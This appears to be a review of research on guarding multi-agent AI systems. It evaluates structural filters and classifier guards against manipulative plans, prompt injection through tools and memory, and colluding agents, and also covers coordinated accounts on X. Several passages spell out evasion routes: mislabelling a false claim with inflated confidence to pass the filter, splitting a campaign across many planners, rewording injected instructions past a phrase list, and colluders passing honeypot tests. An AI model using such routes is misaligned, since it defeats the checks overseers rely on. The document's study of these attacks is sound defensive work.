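The whole margin on burst timing comes from the third manipulative candidate, which combines a hybrid theme, factual claims and burst timing. A message based on it might say, "Neighbors who cooperated earned more last week, and we owe it to each other to join them." A LlamaGuard-style classifier would find little to flag in this text. The structural filter penalizes the plan for its high intensity and burst timing.

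The paper gives a range of 0.88 to 0.95 for the intensity of the manipulative candidates, without a separate value for the factual one, but its other figures help narrow that value down. A pool has an average of 4.95 candidates, of which three are ordinary and 1.95 are manipulative. In a test of different intensity ceilings, the filter rejected 39.4% of candidates at a ceiling of 0.80. That is 1.95 out of 4.95, so it rejected exactly the manipulative ones. At a ceiling of 0.90, it rejected 26.3%, or 1.30 out of 4.95. One of the three manipulative candidates must have passed, and it must be the factual one because the rules on claims still exclude the other two. Its intensity is therefore above 0.80 but no higher than 0.90.

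The baseline's average intensity narrows this down. If the baseline selects the factual burst plan in the 65% of pools that contain it, and the ordinary plan with an intensity of 0.80 in the rest, an intensity of 0.88 gives the reported average:

0.65 × 0.88 + 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.852

By the same reasoning, the plan's risk is about 0.84, since 0.65 × 0.84 + 0.35 × 0.30 is about 0.65, the reported average risk. That is below the baseline's cutoff of 1.0, so the plan passes.

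The next table uses these values to apply both selection rules to the candidates that pass the baseline's cutoff. It assumes that every plan states a confidence of 0.80, that the baseline measures expected effect by the first term of the filter's formula, and that β adds no penalty.

| Candidate | Intensity | Timing | Risk | Expected effect | Filter's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered copy | 0.55 | periodic | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
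| Original plan | 0.70 | periodic | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Raised copy | 0.80 | periodic | 0.30 | 1.04 | 0.29 |
| Factual burst plan | 0.88 | burst | 0.84 | 1.10 | −0.18 |

The baseline selects the burst plan because that plan has the highest expected effect. The structural filter selects the original plan, and the burst plan would rank last even if the hard rules allowed it.

De Curtò and colleagues credit the scoring formula, which penalizes burst timing, with a substantial gain on this measure. The hard rules alone also selected no burst plans, although they contain no rule about timing. They excluded the factual burst plan because its intensity of 0.88 is above the ceiling of 0.80. Every other burst plan in the pools was also too intense, so the study can't separate the effect of a rule on timing from that of a rule on intensity.

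Removing the timing penalty wouldn't have changed the choice at the higher ceilings either. The factual burst plan would still have a risk of at least 0.30, because it is more intense than the raised copy. Its score would be at most 0.31, well below the original plan's 0.54. The penalty could matter for a burst plan of moderate intensity, but no pool contained one.

The reported shares of burst plans also follow almost directly from the 0.65 probability of adding each manipulative candidate. The baseline selects the factual burst plan whenever it is present, which should happen in 65% of pools (65.0% reported). The critique-and-revise baseline leaves a burst in place only when the factual plan is the sole manipulative candidate, which should happen in 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.35, or 8.0%, of pools (8.2% reported). Without a filter, the selected plan is a burst whenever the pool contains any manipulative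 candidate, which should happen in 95.7% of pools (96.0% reported). If the probability had been 0.20, the margin on burst timing would have been about 20 points instead of 65.

### An advantage built into the measure

Composite manipulation risk is an even weaker basis for comparison than burst timing. The structural filter subtracts 0.9 times the risk from each plan's score, so it favors low-risk plans. The LlamaGuard-style baseline only requires risk below 1.0, and among the plans that qualify it favors those with a stronger effect. De Curtò and colleagues then compared the two methods on risk, and the filter scored 0.00 against the baseline's 0.65. This result confirms that the filter's formula works as intended, but it doesn't show that the selected plans would do less harm.

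The baseline's results also depend heavily on its cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.80, it would reject the factual burst plan and select the raised copy, giving it no burst plans and an average risk of 0.30, the same as the hard rules alone. At 0.25, it would also reject the raised copy and would match the full structural filter on every measure in the comparison. An operator who cared about burst timing could therefore have chosen a stricter cutoff. De Curtò and colleagues tested their own filter with eight intensity ceilings but report the baseline with only one cutoff.

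A margin on burst timing would still be useful if bursts did harm, and a later study by largely the same group tested whether they do. *From LLM narratives to parameterized cooperation policies in multi-agent systems* (De Curtò, de Zarzà and colleagues, 2026) compared a burst spread over three consecutive steps with one that delivers a triple dose in a single step. Final cooperation was 0.906 in both, but the single dose caused 3.27 times as much backlash. The 80 simulated agents are simple formulas that receive a number instead of a message, and one of those formulas adds backlash whenever exposure goes above a threshold. The result therefore depends on that threshold, but it suggests that a burst's effect depends on how concentrated it is, which a one-word label in a plan doesn't specify.

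In the same study, the choice of target affected cooperation more than the choice of theme, which raises the question of which fields the filter should restrict. Sending influence to hubs produced a cooperation rate of 0.828, while sending the same dose to random agents produced 0.783. Changing the theme made a difference of at most 0.7 percentage points. Yet the structural filter in the 30-agent study has rules about themes and none about targets, so a planner could aim every message at the hubs, its most effective option, without any penalty.

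A language model can also judge plans by their fields. The July study used one as a critic, which rejected all 20 deliberately risky plans as high risk and approved a moderate plan in all five trials. Comparing the structural filter with this kind of critic would have been feasible and much closer to a test of rules against a classifier.

### Declared labels and the speed of the filter

The structural filter relies on claims labels. In the 30-agent study, these labels were accurate for the manipulative candidates because the experimenters' program wrote those candidates and labeled them correctly. The planner could not label a claim as false, because its prompt allows only "factual" in the claims field. The label therefore gives no information about the planner's own plans.

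No one checked the messages either. The prompt for the model that writes them specifies a short, persuasive text that matches the theme and intensity, but includes nothing about accuracy. A message from a "factual" plan could contain an invented statistic and still get the maximum integrity score.

To get a false claim past the filter, a planner could label it factual, choose a moral theme and periodic timing, and set the intensity to 0.70. If it also stated a confidence of 0.90, the plan would score 0.90 × 1.20 − 0.42 = 0.66. An honest plan with the same intensity and a confidence of 0.80 would score 0.54. The filter would rank the false plan higher because the planner also supplies the confidence value. A guard that read the finished message might catch the falsehood.

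The timing label has a similar weakness. It describes what one planner intends to do, and the filter doesn't count messages as they arrive or keep a record from one decision to the next. If twenty planners each submitted one periodic plan to recommend Supplier B in the same minute, the filter would pass all twenty plans, and a guard would pass the twenty messages, because both judge each item separately. A cap on messages per recipient would stop this campaign, but the study didn't test one.

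One advantage of the filter is its speed. De Curtò and colleagues timed 20,000 decisions and found an average of 0.78 microseconds, about a million times faster than the quickest Llama Guard 3 call mentioned earlier. But the filter only compares a few values, while Llama Guard processes a whole conversation. The LlamaGuard-style baseline also works from a few fields, so it would presumably be about as fast as the filter. In a working system, the language models that write the plan and the message would account for nearly all of the delay. The main practical benefit is that an operator can add these rules with almost no extra delay and still use a guard to check the text.

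### The earlier 80-agent study

In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) tested an earlier version of the filter, with the same hard rules, on 80 agents. The program again offers the filter up to six candidates, many of them manipulative. The agents are formulas instead of language models, and their probability of cooperating increases with the amount of influence they have absorbed, which de Curtò and de Zarzà call exposure. The test did not include a LlamaGuard-style classifier as a baseline.

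The first column of the table gives the ECS from one run, with the standard deviation over its last 15 steps. The second gives the average ECS over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals. The remaining figures are from the single run.

| | ECS, one run | ECS, five runs | Cooperation | Autonomy | Integrity | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full filter | 0.741 ± 0.047 | 0.737 (0.730–0.744) | 0.770 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.135 |
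| Hard rules only | 0.733 ± 0.042 | 0.726 (0.717–0.737) | 0.802 | 0.960 | 0.988 | 0.370 |
| No filter | 0.645 ± 0.056 | 0.650 (0.633–0.669) | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.959 | 1.235 |

Both filters did clearly better than no filter, but the difference between them is much less certain. It was 0.008 in the single run, where scores fluctuated by more than 0.04 from step to step, and 0.011 over five runs, with overlapping intervals and a p-value of 0.22. De Curtò and de Zarzà nevertheless conclude that hard rules alone are insufficient, which doesn't fit well with the later finding that the hard rules account for the benefit.

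Even this small difference may not come from the filter choosing better plans. In the full-filter condition, the program also multiplied every dose of influence by 0.70 and raised the rate at which exposure fades from 0.06 to 0.09 per step. Average exposure is roughly proportional to the dose divided by this rate, so these two changes alone would reduce it to about 47% of its previous level. The filter's preference for milder plans, with an average intensity of 0.570 instead of 0.640, would reduce it only to about 89%. The autonomy formula subtracts a multiple of exposure, so lower exposure automatically raises the autonomy score.

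Manipulation also had different effects in the two studies. Among the 80 agents, the unfiltered planner achieved the highest cooperation, 0.873, using fear-themed plans every time. Among the 30 language-model agents, manipulation did not increase cooperation. When de Curtò and colleagues replaced those agents with formulas, cooperation rose to 0.922 without a filter, compared with 0.728 with one. Whether the planner can manipulate the group thus depends heavily on how the researchers model the agents.

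The scoring of integrity changed even more between the studies. In the 80-agent study, the unfiltered planner chose the fear-themed, misleading plan at all ten opportunities and still averaged 0.959 on integrity, while the same behavior scores 0 in the 30-agent study. ECS values from the two studies can't be compared, and the size of the filter's advantage depends largely on how severely the researchers penalized a misleading label.

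### Replication and criticism

The 30-agent study appears to have no independent replication or published criticism. The journal received the paper on 2 May 2026 and accepted it on 21 May, and the related studies all come from overlapping groups of researchers. De Curtò and colleagues have published their code, and they write that operational claims would require tests with people and with attackers who try to defeat the filter. Zhang, Black and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* that many systems described as multi-agent lack autonomy, social interaction and structured environments. The guard comparison is an extreme case because it has no agents.

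A useful replication would turn every candidate plan into a message and run Llama Guard on the messages, both with its standard categories and with a custom category for manipulation. It would include burst plans of moderate intensity and plans with false labels, and vary the cutoffs of both defences. Independent raters would need to judge whether the messages were misleading, so that neither defence was evaluated by its own scores.

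## Experiments with guards and structural defences in teams of agents

In these experiments, language-model agents work together on a task while an attacker controls some of the agents or some of the material they read. Unlike the comparison by de Curtò and colleagues, these experiments use real messages, and one experiment includes Llama Guard.

### How the experiments work

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with the usual design. Eight agents running on GPT-4o-mini answer a multiple-choice question about the "appeal to joy", the fallacy of recommending an action only because it will make someone happier. Three have instructions to argue for a wrong option. In the first round, all five honest agents choose the right answer. The agents then read each other's reasons and answer again, and by the end all eight agree on the wrong option.

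The attacker can get into such a team by several routes, including an agent's instructions, the results of outside tools, and the shared memory where agents keep notes. Researchers repeat the test on many questions, with and without each defence, and compare the outcomes.

Studies define attack success differently, so their rates aren't comparable. Yan and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of agents that end up compromised. They also report how often the team withstands the attack, which can happen even if a few members are compromised.

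### Guards in teams that answer quiz questions

Yan and colleagues compared four guards with PropGuard, their own defence, on a randomly connected network of agents. ThinkGuard is a guard trained to reason more slowly and deliberately. The table gives attack success rates for three sets of quiz questions (common sense, academic subjects and mathematics), for malicious instructions in tool results, and for false material in memory. The last column is the average of these five rates.

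| | Common sense | Academic | Math | Tools | Memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44.7% | 44.3% | 26.7% | 48.3% | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| Llama Guard | 36.3% | 38.7% | 23.7% | 46.3% | 40.0% | 37.0% |
| WildGuard | 30.7% | 33.7% | 22.3% | 40.7% | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| ThinkGuard | 27.3% | 28.3% | 16.7% | 35.3% | 30.3% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 25.3% | 22.0% | 15.3% | 19.7% | 22.0% | 20.9% |
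| PropGuard | 18.3% | 12.3% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 7.7% | 10.3% |

Llama Guard lowered the average by only 5 percentage points, and by 2 points on tool attacks. PropGuard beat Llama Guard by 39 points on tool attacks and 32 on memory attacks, compared with 18 to 26 on the quiz questions.

This is weak evidence that guards stop openly misleading content. The attackers argued for plainly wrong answers, and most of the attacks that worked without a defence still worked with Llama Guard. None of Llama Guard's categories covers such answers. Yan and colleagues may also have used the oldest version, since they cite the 2023 paper.

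They instead attribute the gap to guards judging the current message or an agent's current state without tracing how influence travels. That is probably part of the explanation, but Qwen3Guard has the same limitation and still halved the average rate. The two guards differ by 16 points on average, while Qwen3Guard and PropGuard differ by less than 11. It is unclear why Qwen3Guard did so well, since its categories don't cover wrong quiz answers either.

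On average, teams withstood the attack on 58% of tasks with no defence, 63% with Llama Guard, 81% with Qwen3Guard and 91% with PropGuard. All the underlying percentages are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 tasks per test. If so, PropGuard beat Qwen3Guard by 50 tasks to 47 on common-sense questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its lead of 58 to 49 on tool attacks is probably not due to chance.

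The same study includes three earlier defences that map the traffic between agents and look for abnormal members. They did not consistently protect better than defences that read the text. On the same network, the average attack success rate was 23.1% with G-Safeguard, 22.9% with GUARDIAN and 19.6% with INFA-Guard, about the same as with Qwen3Guard. Tool attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time when a reviewing agent read and corrected each message before delivery, a lower rate than with any of the three. On math questions, however, the reviewing agent raised the attack success rate from 26.7% to 41.3%.

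### How PropGuard traces influence

Suppose someone plants a note in a team's shared memory that falsely states that Supplier A lost a customer's data. Agent 2 reads the note and repeats the claim to Agent 4, which passes it to Agent 5 a round later. A guard that checks Agent 4's message receives a calm summary of what a colleague reported, with no sign that the claim came from a planted note.

PropGuard records the messages passed between agents as a graph, with a node for each agent in each round. It links each node to the same agent's node in the next round and to every agent that used its message. A small neural network gives each node a risk score based on the agents' replies. The three nodes with the highest scores become starting points.

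A language model with 4 billion parameters, called the inspector, explores the neighboring nodes from each starting point. It can read each node's full record, including incoming messages, memory and tool results. At each step it either adds one node to a group of suspicious nodes or stops. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether each node in the group is harmful and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, the memory or the agent itself. A harmful node with no harmful node leading into it counts as a source. In the supplier example, the source would be Agent 2 at the moment it read the note. PropGuard would clean the memory and rerun every later step that depended on it.

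Yan and colleagues train the inspector by rewarding it for the groups it selects. For a group H, the reward is

R(H) = λ₁ · F1(H, Z) + λ₂ · Σ (p(v) − γ)

Z is the set of nodes that the attack contaminated, which the researchers know because they staged the attack. F1 measures how well H matches Z. The sum runs over every node v in H, where p(v) is the node's risk score and γ is a fixed penalty per node, so adding low-risk nodes reduces the reward. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part.

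The full record contributes more to PropGuard's performance than the map does. When Yan and colleagues gave PropGuard only the agents' replies, the success rate of attacks against it rose from 7.3% to 23.0% for tool attacks and from 7.7% to 25.7% for memory attacks. Both of these higher rates are slightly worse than Qwen3Guard's. PropGuard is not a structural filter, since it uses language models to judge the text. Its advantage comes from combining that judgment with evidence about where each statement came from.

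PropGuard had one advantage in the comparison because its scorer and inspector were trained on simulated attacks, and the inspector was trained on the same kind of random network that the comparison used, while the guards are general products. This advantage doesn't seem to depend on the network's shape, because the same inspector kept the attack success rate between 5% and 21% on chains, trees and stars.

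The results also describe a defence that acts only after the agents have finished three rounds of discussion. Rerunning the discussion can correct a quiz answer, but it can't recall an email that an agent has already sent.

### Agents that collude

In most of these tests, the attackers push the same wrong answer without helping each other. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes when they cooperate. Two of the five agents in a team are attackers, and the team has up to three rounds for each question. The test uses 100 questions from each of five sets on general knowledge, arithmetic and programming.

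The researchers defined three forms of collusion. In false consensus, the attackers endorse each other to make agreement seem widespread. In targeted suppression, they keep questioning one member until the others stop trusting it. In group exclusion, they accept each other's views and reject everyone else's. The attackers' instructions call for professional language, so a guard with a standard hazard list would have little to flag.

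The table gives the share of questions on which attackers misled the team. In the first two rows, the same number of attackers act independently.

| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, false facts | 31.6% | 32.4% | 47.4% |
| Independent, disruptive personality | 28.0% | 32.8% | 26.8% |
| False consensus | 46.4% | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| Targeted suppression | 42.8% | 50.6% | 47.8% |
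| Group exclusion | 43.8% | 43.8% | 54.4% |

Tao and colleagues report that collusion raised attack success by up to 15%. This matches the gap of 14.8 percentage points between the best collusive and best independent attacks on DeepSeek-V3.1, but the gap was 19.2 points on Qwen3-32B and 7.0 on Qwen3-235B. All nine collusive results were higher than the best independent result on the same model, so the finding that collusion raises attack success is credible.

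The size of the effect is less certain. In a separate set of results, apparently for the same DeepSeek model and fully connected team, the three collusive attacks succeeded 53.6% to 57.2% of the time, instead of 42.8% to 46.4%. This unexplained difference of 7 to 14 points is nearly as large as the effect.

### Detecting mutual support

GroupGuard begins with an auditor, a language-model agent that labels every message as support, questioning or information. From these labels it builds a network of who supports and who questions whom, and looks for clusters of agents that support each other. For false consensus, the suspicion score of a cluster is

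suspicion = 0.5 × loyalty + 0.5 × aggression

Loyalty is the average strength of support between members, and aggression is the average strength of members' questioning of outsiders. Group exclusion uses the share of outsiders that the cluster has questioned instead of aggression.

If two agents in a team of five support each other with strength 1, and each questions the same two colleagues with strength 0.5, their loyalty is 1. Four of the six pairs of a member and an outsider have a strength of 0.5, for a total of 2, so aggression is 2/6, or 0.33. The suspicion score is 0.67. Two honest agents that had found the same mistake in their colleagues' work would get the same score.

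To separate these cases, GroupGuard gives suspicious agents a honeypot test, a set of questions designed to make attackers reveal themselves. In one, the agent must say how it would react if a colleague criticized its schedule. Thanking the colleague gets a low score, and gathering allies to argue back gets the highest. If an agent fails the test, GroupGuard permanently removes its outgoing connections, so other agents no longer receive its messages. Tao and colleagues call this pruning. Under false consensus, the DeepSeek team's average accuracy recovered to 94.2% after pruning.

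Across the nine combinations of attack and model, GroupGuard's detection accuracy ranged from 71.2% to 88.0% and averaged about 80%. G-Safeguard, which needs training, averaged 79%. AutoDefense, in which a team of language models analyzes the text, averaged 68%. This comparison is the best evidence in these studies that patterns of interaction reveal collusion better than the text alone, although the auditor has to read the messages to find the patterns.

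The network was much less effective by itself. For false consensus, detection accuracy was 63.4% with monitoring alone and 83.2% after adding the honeypot test. If accuracy here means the share of agents classified correctly, a detector that flagged no agents would score 60%, because three of the five agents are honest. On that reading, most of the improvement over that baseline came from questioning the suspects.

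The monitoring rule for targeted suppression can hardly have worked in teams this small. It counts an agent as a victim only if the questioning that agent receives exceeds the team's average by a set number of standard deviations, two by default. In a group of five numbers, none can be more than two standard deviations above the average. Accuracy stayed above 84% even when Tao and colleagues tried thresholds of three and four, which are impossible to reach, so the detections must have come from another part of the system.

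Another problem is that the results for larger teams appear to include a copying error. The reported accuracies for teams of 20 agents with GroupGuard are 83.2%, 85.4% and 88.0% under the three attacks, identical to the detection accuracies for DeepSeek teams of five.

### Honest agents isolated by mistake

The main risk of pruning is silencing an honest critic. GroupGuard's precision ranged from 71.2% to 90.1% across the attacks and question sets, so about 10% to 29% of the agents it identified as attackers were honest.

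The following table converts the precision and recall that Tao and colleagues report into numbers of agents for 100 teams, which would contain 200 colluders and 300 honest agents. The conversion is valid only if Tao and colleagues calculated both figures over individual agents.

| | Precision | Recall | Colluders isolated | Honest agents isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False consensus, general knowledge | 78.3% | 88.8% | 178 of 200 | 49 of 300 |
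| Targeted suppression, programming | 71.2% | 74.5% | 149 of 200 | 60 of 300 |
| Group exclusion, programming | 90.1% | 97.8% | 196 of 200 | 21 of 300 |

Tao and colleagues consider this precise enough to protect legitimate critics. But in the middle row, one honest agent in five is permanently silenced, and the agents most likely to look aggressive are those that object to a popular mistake. At the top row's error rates, if only one agent in a hundred colluded, about 95% of the isolated agents would be honest.

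Other defences limit the damage from a false accusation. INFA-Guard distinguishes attackers from "infected" agents, meaning honest ones that have adopted the attackers' view. It replaces the attackers but only corrects the infected agents' output, and it leaves all connections between agents in place.

PropGuard corrects the agents it identifies as sources instead of cutting them off. In one memory attack, it started its search only from honest agents that the attackers had influenced. The inspector still traced the attack back to every attacker, but it also named one honest agent as a source. PropGuard had that agent rewrite its reply, and the team reached the right answer. When Yan and colleagues replaced this repair step with pruning in a separate test, the share of attacks that teams withstood fell from 96.7% to 86.7% for tool attacks and from 93.3% to 85.0% for memory attacks.

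### A classifier against phrase matching

*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence in favor of model-based classifiers. In the paper's system, a planner divides a question into parts, three workers answer them using a tool and shared memory, and another model combines the results. The attacker's instruction asks for a harmless marker text, and the attack succeeds if that text appears in the final answer. Each condition has 30 questions.

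The researchers' own defence, ChannelGuard, checks text at six points where it passes from one part of the system to another. It converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares that list with the lists for 20 known attack phrases. If the similarity is 0.60 or more, it blocks the text. If the similarity is between 0.42 and 0.60, it passes on only the first two sentences. A check takes about 5 milliseconds and needs no call to a large model.

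They compared it with other defences, including LLM-Guard, which here is a stand-in that uses a Claude model to classify the user's input. It is neither Llama Guard nor the GPT-4o-based LLM Guard that Kang and colleagues tested. The table gives attack success rates for instructions placed directly in the user's message and for versions that an attacker reworded to avoid the phrase list.

| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
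|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no defence | 33.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Direct, ChannelGuard | 16.7% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct, LLM-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded, no defence | 66.7% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Reworded, ChannelGuard | 66.7% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Reworded, LLM-Guard | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |

ChannelGuard and LLM-Guard differ by only one to five cases per model on direct attacks, or 9 out of 90 in total, but the gap is much larger on reworded attacks. With ChannelGuard, 55 of 90 succeeded, compared with 56 with no defence, while LLM-Guard stopped all of them on the two smaller models. A classifier that uses the meaning of the text can detect the same request in new words, which a fixed list of phrases often can't.

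LLM-Guard's 43.3% on GPT-5 is puzzling, because a classifier that reads only the user's input should give the same result whichever model runs the agents. The attacks or settings may have differed between the runs.

ChannelGuard had little effect on harmless requests. It raised no false alarms on the two smaller models and had a false positive rate of 3.3% on GPT-5, and accuracy on 30 math problems didn't change. But with only 30 harmless questions, a filter could raise no false alarms even if its underlying false positive rate were nearly 10%. Hossain and colleagues checked how another filter treated harmless requests and dismissed its zero on GPT-5 as spurious. An operator would need to check LLM-Guard's zeros the same way before relying on them.

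ChannelGuard also checks tool results, memory and messages between agents, which an input classifier never receives. It blocked all 30 tool attacks on each of five models, but this extra coverage seldom changed the outcome. With no defence, only 2 of the 30 attacks succeeded on Qwen3-4B and none succeeded on the other four models.

These tests provide little evidence about structural filters, since ChannelGuard also bases its decisions on the text. In the condition closest to coordinated influence, the attacker told every worker to agree on the same answer. With no defence, only 2 of 30 attacks succeeded on each of the two smaller models. ChannelGuard stopped both on Qwen3-4B and neither on Llama-3.1-8B, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

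Hossain and colleagues also recorded which part of the system stopped each attack. On GPT-5 with no added defence, none of 90 tool and memory attacks succeeded. A filter run by Microsoft's Azure, which hosted the model, stopped 54 of them, and the model itself stopped the other 36. Someone testing a new defence on this system could easily credit it with protection that the filter and the model already provided.

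### Guards with more context

A guard could also receive a whole trajectory, the record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. Kachuee and colleagues tested two guards of this kind, AgentDoG and AgentDoG-1.5, alongside their own MAS-Guard and Meta's LlamaFirewall. LlamaFirewall combines checks for injected instructions, unsafe code and actions that depart from the user's goal. The six benchmarks in the study contain 6,615 attacks and 1,850 harmless tasks.

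The table's first three columns are for agents running on GPT-5.6-Terra. "Spreading instructions" refers to ACIArena, a benchmark in which malicious instructions pass from agent to agent. The last column is for TAMAS, a benchmark that includes collusion and impersonation. Its agents ran on Grok-4.3, which was more vulnerable to these attacks.

| | Attack success, all six | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success, spreading instructions | Attack success, TAMAS |
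|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.1% | 50.0% | 24.0% | 33.2% |
| LlamaFirewall | 22.1% | 48.5% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| AgentDoG | 13.0% | 25.5% | 23.4% | 11.0% |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 19.1% | 37.7% | 22.2% | 11.0% |
| MAS-Guard | 4.8% | 48.4% | 11.0% | 8.5% |

On TAMAS, the trajectory guards performed almost as well as MAS-Guard, with overlapping margins of error. They also met the study's standard for harmless tasks, so more context seems to help a classifier on that benchmark.

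The other columns are much less encouraging. AgentDoG halved both overall attack success and the number of harmless tasks that the agents completed. On the benchmark of spreading instructions, both trajectory guards left GPT-5.6-Terra almost as vulnerable as before. They helped weaker systems more, with AgentDoG reducing the rate on Grok-4.3 from 58.1% to 36.0%.

MAS-Guard's classifiers judge an event using the preceding events, the sender, the receiver and a written description of each agent's role. In one education task, a request about one student's quiz grew into a request for every student's individual records. The check inside the agent and the rules on routes and formats allowed it, but a check of the content against the agent's role blocked it.

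Kachuee and colleagues also measured what each part contributes, again with GPT-5.6-Terra. Their structural rules cover permitted routes, message formats and capabilities, and the content checks cover the topics each agent may send or receive.

| | All six benchmarks | Spreading instructions | TAMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.1% | 24.0% | 7.6% |
| Structural rules only | 26.4% | 22.3% | 7.3% |
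| Content checks only | 21.7% | 12.0% | 2.0% |
| Checks inside each agent only | 7.8% | 23.8% | 5.9% |
| All three | 4.8% | 11.0% | 2.5% |

This is the clearest test of purely structural rules in these studies, and the rules achieved almost nothing on their own. Attackers who used permitted routes and ordinary formats got past them. The test is narrow, though, because none of the rules limited how many messages an agent could send or how much weight other agents gave those messages.

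MAS-Guard also had more preparation than the systems it was compared with. For each benchmark, an AI coding agent wrote its role descriptions and rules from the documentation and sample cases that weren't part of the test, and the researchers tuned its prompts automatically. A developer could do something similar for a real product by writing careful descriptions, but an off-the-shelf guard comes without them.

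### Bursts and attackers who adapt

The main outcome in all these studies is attack success, and none reports burst timing. Most of the quiz experiments couldn't measure it, because the agents speak in rounds rather than in real time. The results are therefore only indirect evidence for or against the claim that structural filters do better on secondary risk measures.

MAS-Guard lets an operator set two rules that involve time. The first isolates an agent if a large enough share of its events within a certain period violate policy. Twenty polite recommendations for Supplier B would violate none, so this wouldn't stop them. The second is a deadline for checking an event, after which the current version lets the event through. A burst of events large enough to slow the guard might therefore get some through before their checks finish, although Kachuee and colleagues didn't test this.

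Attackers also make up an unusually large share of these teams, at two of five agents in the GroupGuard experiments and three of eight in the fallacy example. A defence that detects such a large minority may not detect twenty attackers among thousands of agents. Quiz questions make the task easier still, because each has a known answer, so researchers can tell whether the group went wrong.

All four groups of researchers tested a defence of their own, and three found that it did best or nearly best overall. Hossain and colleagues instead report that a competing classifier beat their defence, ChannelGuard, which makes that result more credible. They are also the only group that clearly gave the attacker knowledge of the defence, and rewording was enough to defeat it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may imitate honest behaviour. A colluder that recognized the honeypot questions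 could keep its connections just by choosing the polite answers.

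## Evidence from live platforms and deployed agents

Studies of live platforms cover real senders pursuing their own aims, and sometimes millions of messages, but researchers give up experimental control. They can't rerun the first weeks of a war with a different filter, and they seldom know who operates an account or why. None of the researchers below ran a guard classifier and a structural filter on the same traffic, so their results are only indirect evidence about the claim under test.

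### Coordinated groups on X

Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, analyzed about 4.5 million posts by 1.5 million accounts, nearly all from 7 October to 15 December 2023. They looked for accounts that kept retweeting the same accounts or sharing the same hashtags, links, words or images. For each of these five signals, they counted how often each account used each item, gave rare items more weight, and calculated how similar each pair of accounts was. Two accounts that kept retweeting the same obscure news page would score high. The researchers linked only the most similar pairs, about one in 100,000, and treated connected groups of at least six accounts as coordinated.

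This produced 11 groups with 541 accounts. Eight groups shared retweet targets and three pasted the same text. No pair of accounts was similar enough in hashtags, links or images to meet the cutoff. None of the five signals uses the time of a post, so the results don't show whether the groups posted in bursts.

Elmas and colleagues then examined the 191 posts that at least five members of the same group had retweeted. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 as misleading, a label that covered false, contested and deceptively presented claims, and one researcher verified those 12. Nobody appears to have checked the other 179, so the true number could be higher. The 12 posts made three claims: that Israel had struck a hospital in Gaza, which independent investigations still dispute, that a dead hostage had been found alive, and that Al Jazeera had staged footage of bodies.

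The table shows six of the groups. The last two columns compare members' posts with those of accounts outside the groups. Zero means no difference, and +0.46 means a random member scored higher than a random outsider about 73% of the time.

| What the group mainly shared | Misleading posts | Toxicity | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts tied to Iran's Supreme Leader | 6 | +0.10 | +0.36 |
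| Posts from an Indian fact-checking organization | 5 | −0.27 | +0.44 |
| Posts from an Indonesian news aggregator | 1 | +0.35 | +0.26 |
| Posts from Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist organization | 0 | +0.46 | +0.45 |
| Posts from Tanzeem-e-Islami, a Pakistani religious organization | 0 | −0.20 | +0.71 |
| A Quaker lobby's appeal for a ceasefire | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Neither toxicity nor fear identified the groups that spread misleading claims. The most toxic group had no misleading posts, while the fact-checking group had five and was less toxic than ordinary users. A filter that reacts to hostile language would probably have flagged the wrong group. Across all 11 groups, the rank correlation with the number of misleading posts was 0.32 for toxicity and −0.05 for fear. Elmas and colleagues call these signals uncorrelated, but 11 groups are too few to show that, since a correlation would have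 to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant. The fact-checking group also posted mostly in Hindi, for which the toxicity and emotion scores are less reliable.

Their finding that misleading posts are concentrated in three groups is also less certain than it looks. They calculate that random labels would be this concentrated only 3.9% of the time, but the calculation treats the 12 posts as independent. Five posts that repeat one claim will tend to fall in the same group. A fourth group pasted a version of the hospital claim word for word, but its posts had too few retweets to be counted.

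### Removing the top amplifiers

Elmas and colleagues simulated removing accounts from these groups. The groups had 178 members who had retweeted at least one of the 12 misleading posts, for a total of 237 retweets. Removing the nine most frequent retweeters eliminated 18.6% of these retweets, and five of the posts lost all their coordinated retweets. Removing 30 accounts eliminated 37.1%, but no additional post lost all its coordinated retweets.

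Eight accounts had retweeted five misleading posts each, and they are evidently the eight members of the fact-checking group. Removing the top nine accounts therefore removed that whole group and one other account. Of the 178 accounts, 147 had retweeted only one misleading post, so each later removal had little effect.

This ranking requires someone to know which posts are misleading. Without that knowledge, a platform could rank accounts by how often they retweet any of the 191 posts, which a program can do without analyzing their content. The accounts at the top of that list mostly amplified advocacy, so when Elmas and colleagues removed the top 30, they eliminated far fewer misleading retweets, and every misleading post kept some coordinated retweets.

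Even the better ranking affects only retweets by the groups themselves. The false report about the hostage had 691 retweets, of which 44 came from the group that promoted it. Removing the group would have left 647, or fewer if some of the other users saw the post only because of the group. The simulation also assumes that nobody opens a replacement account.

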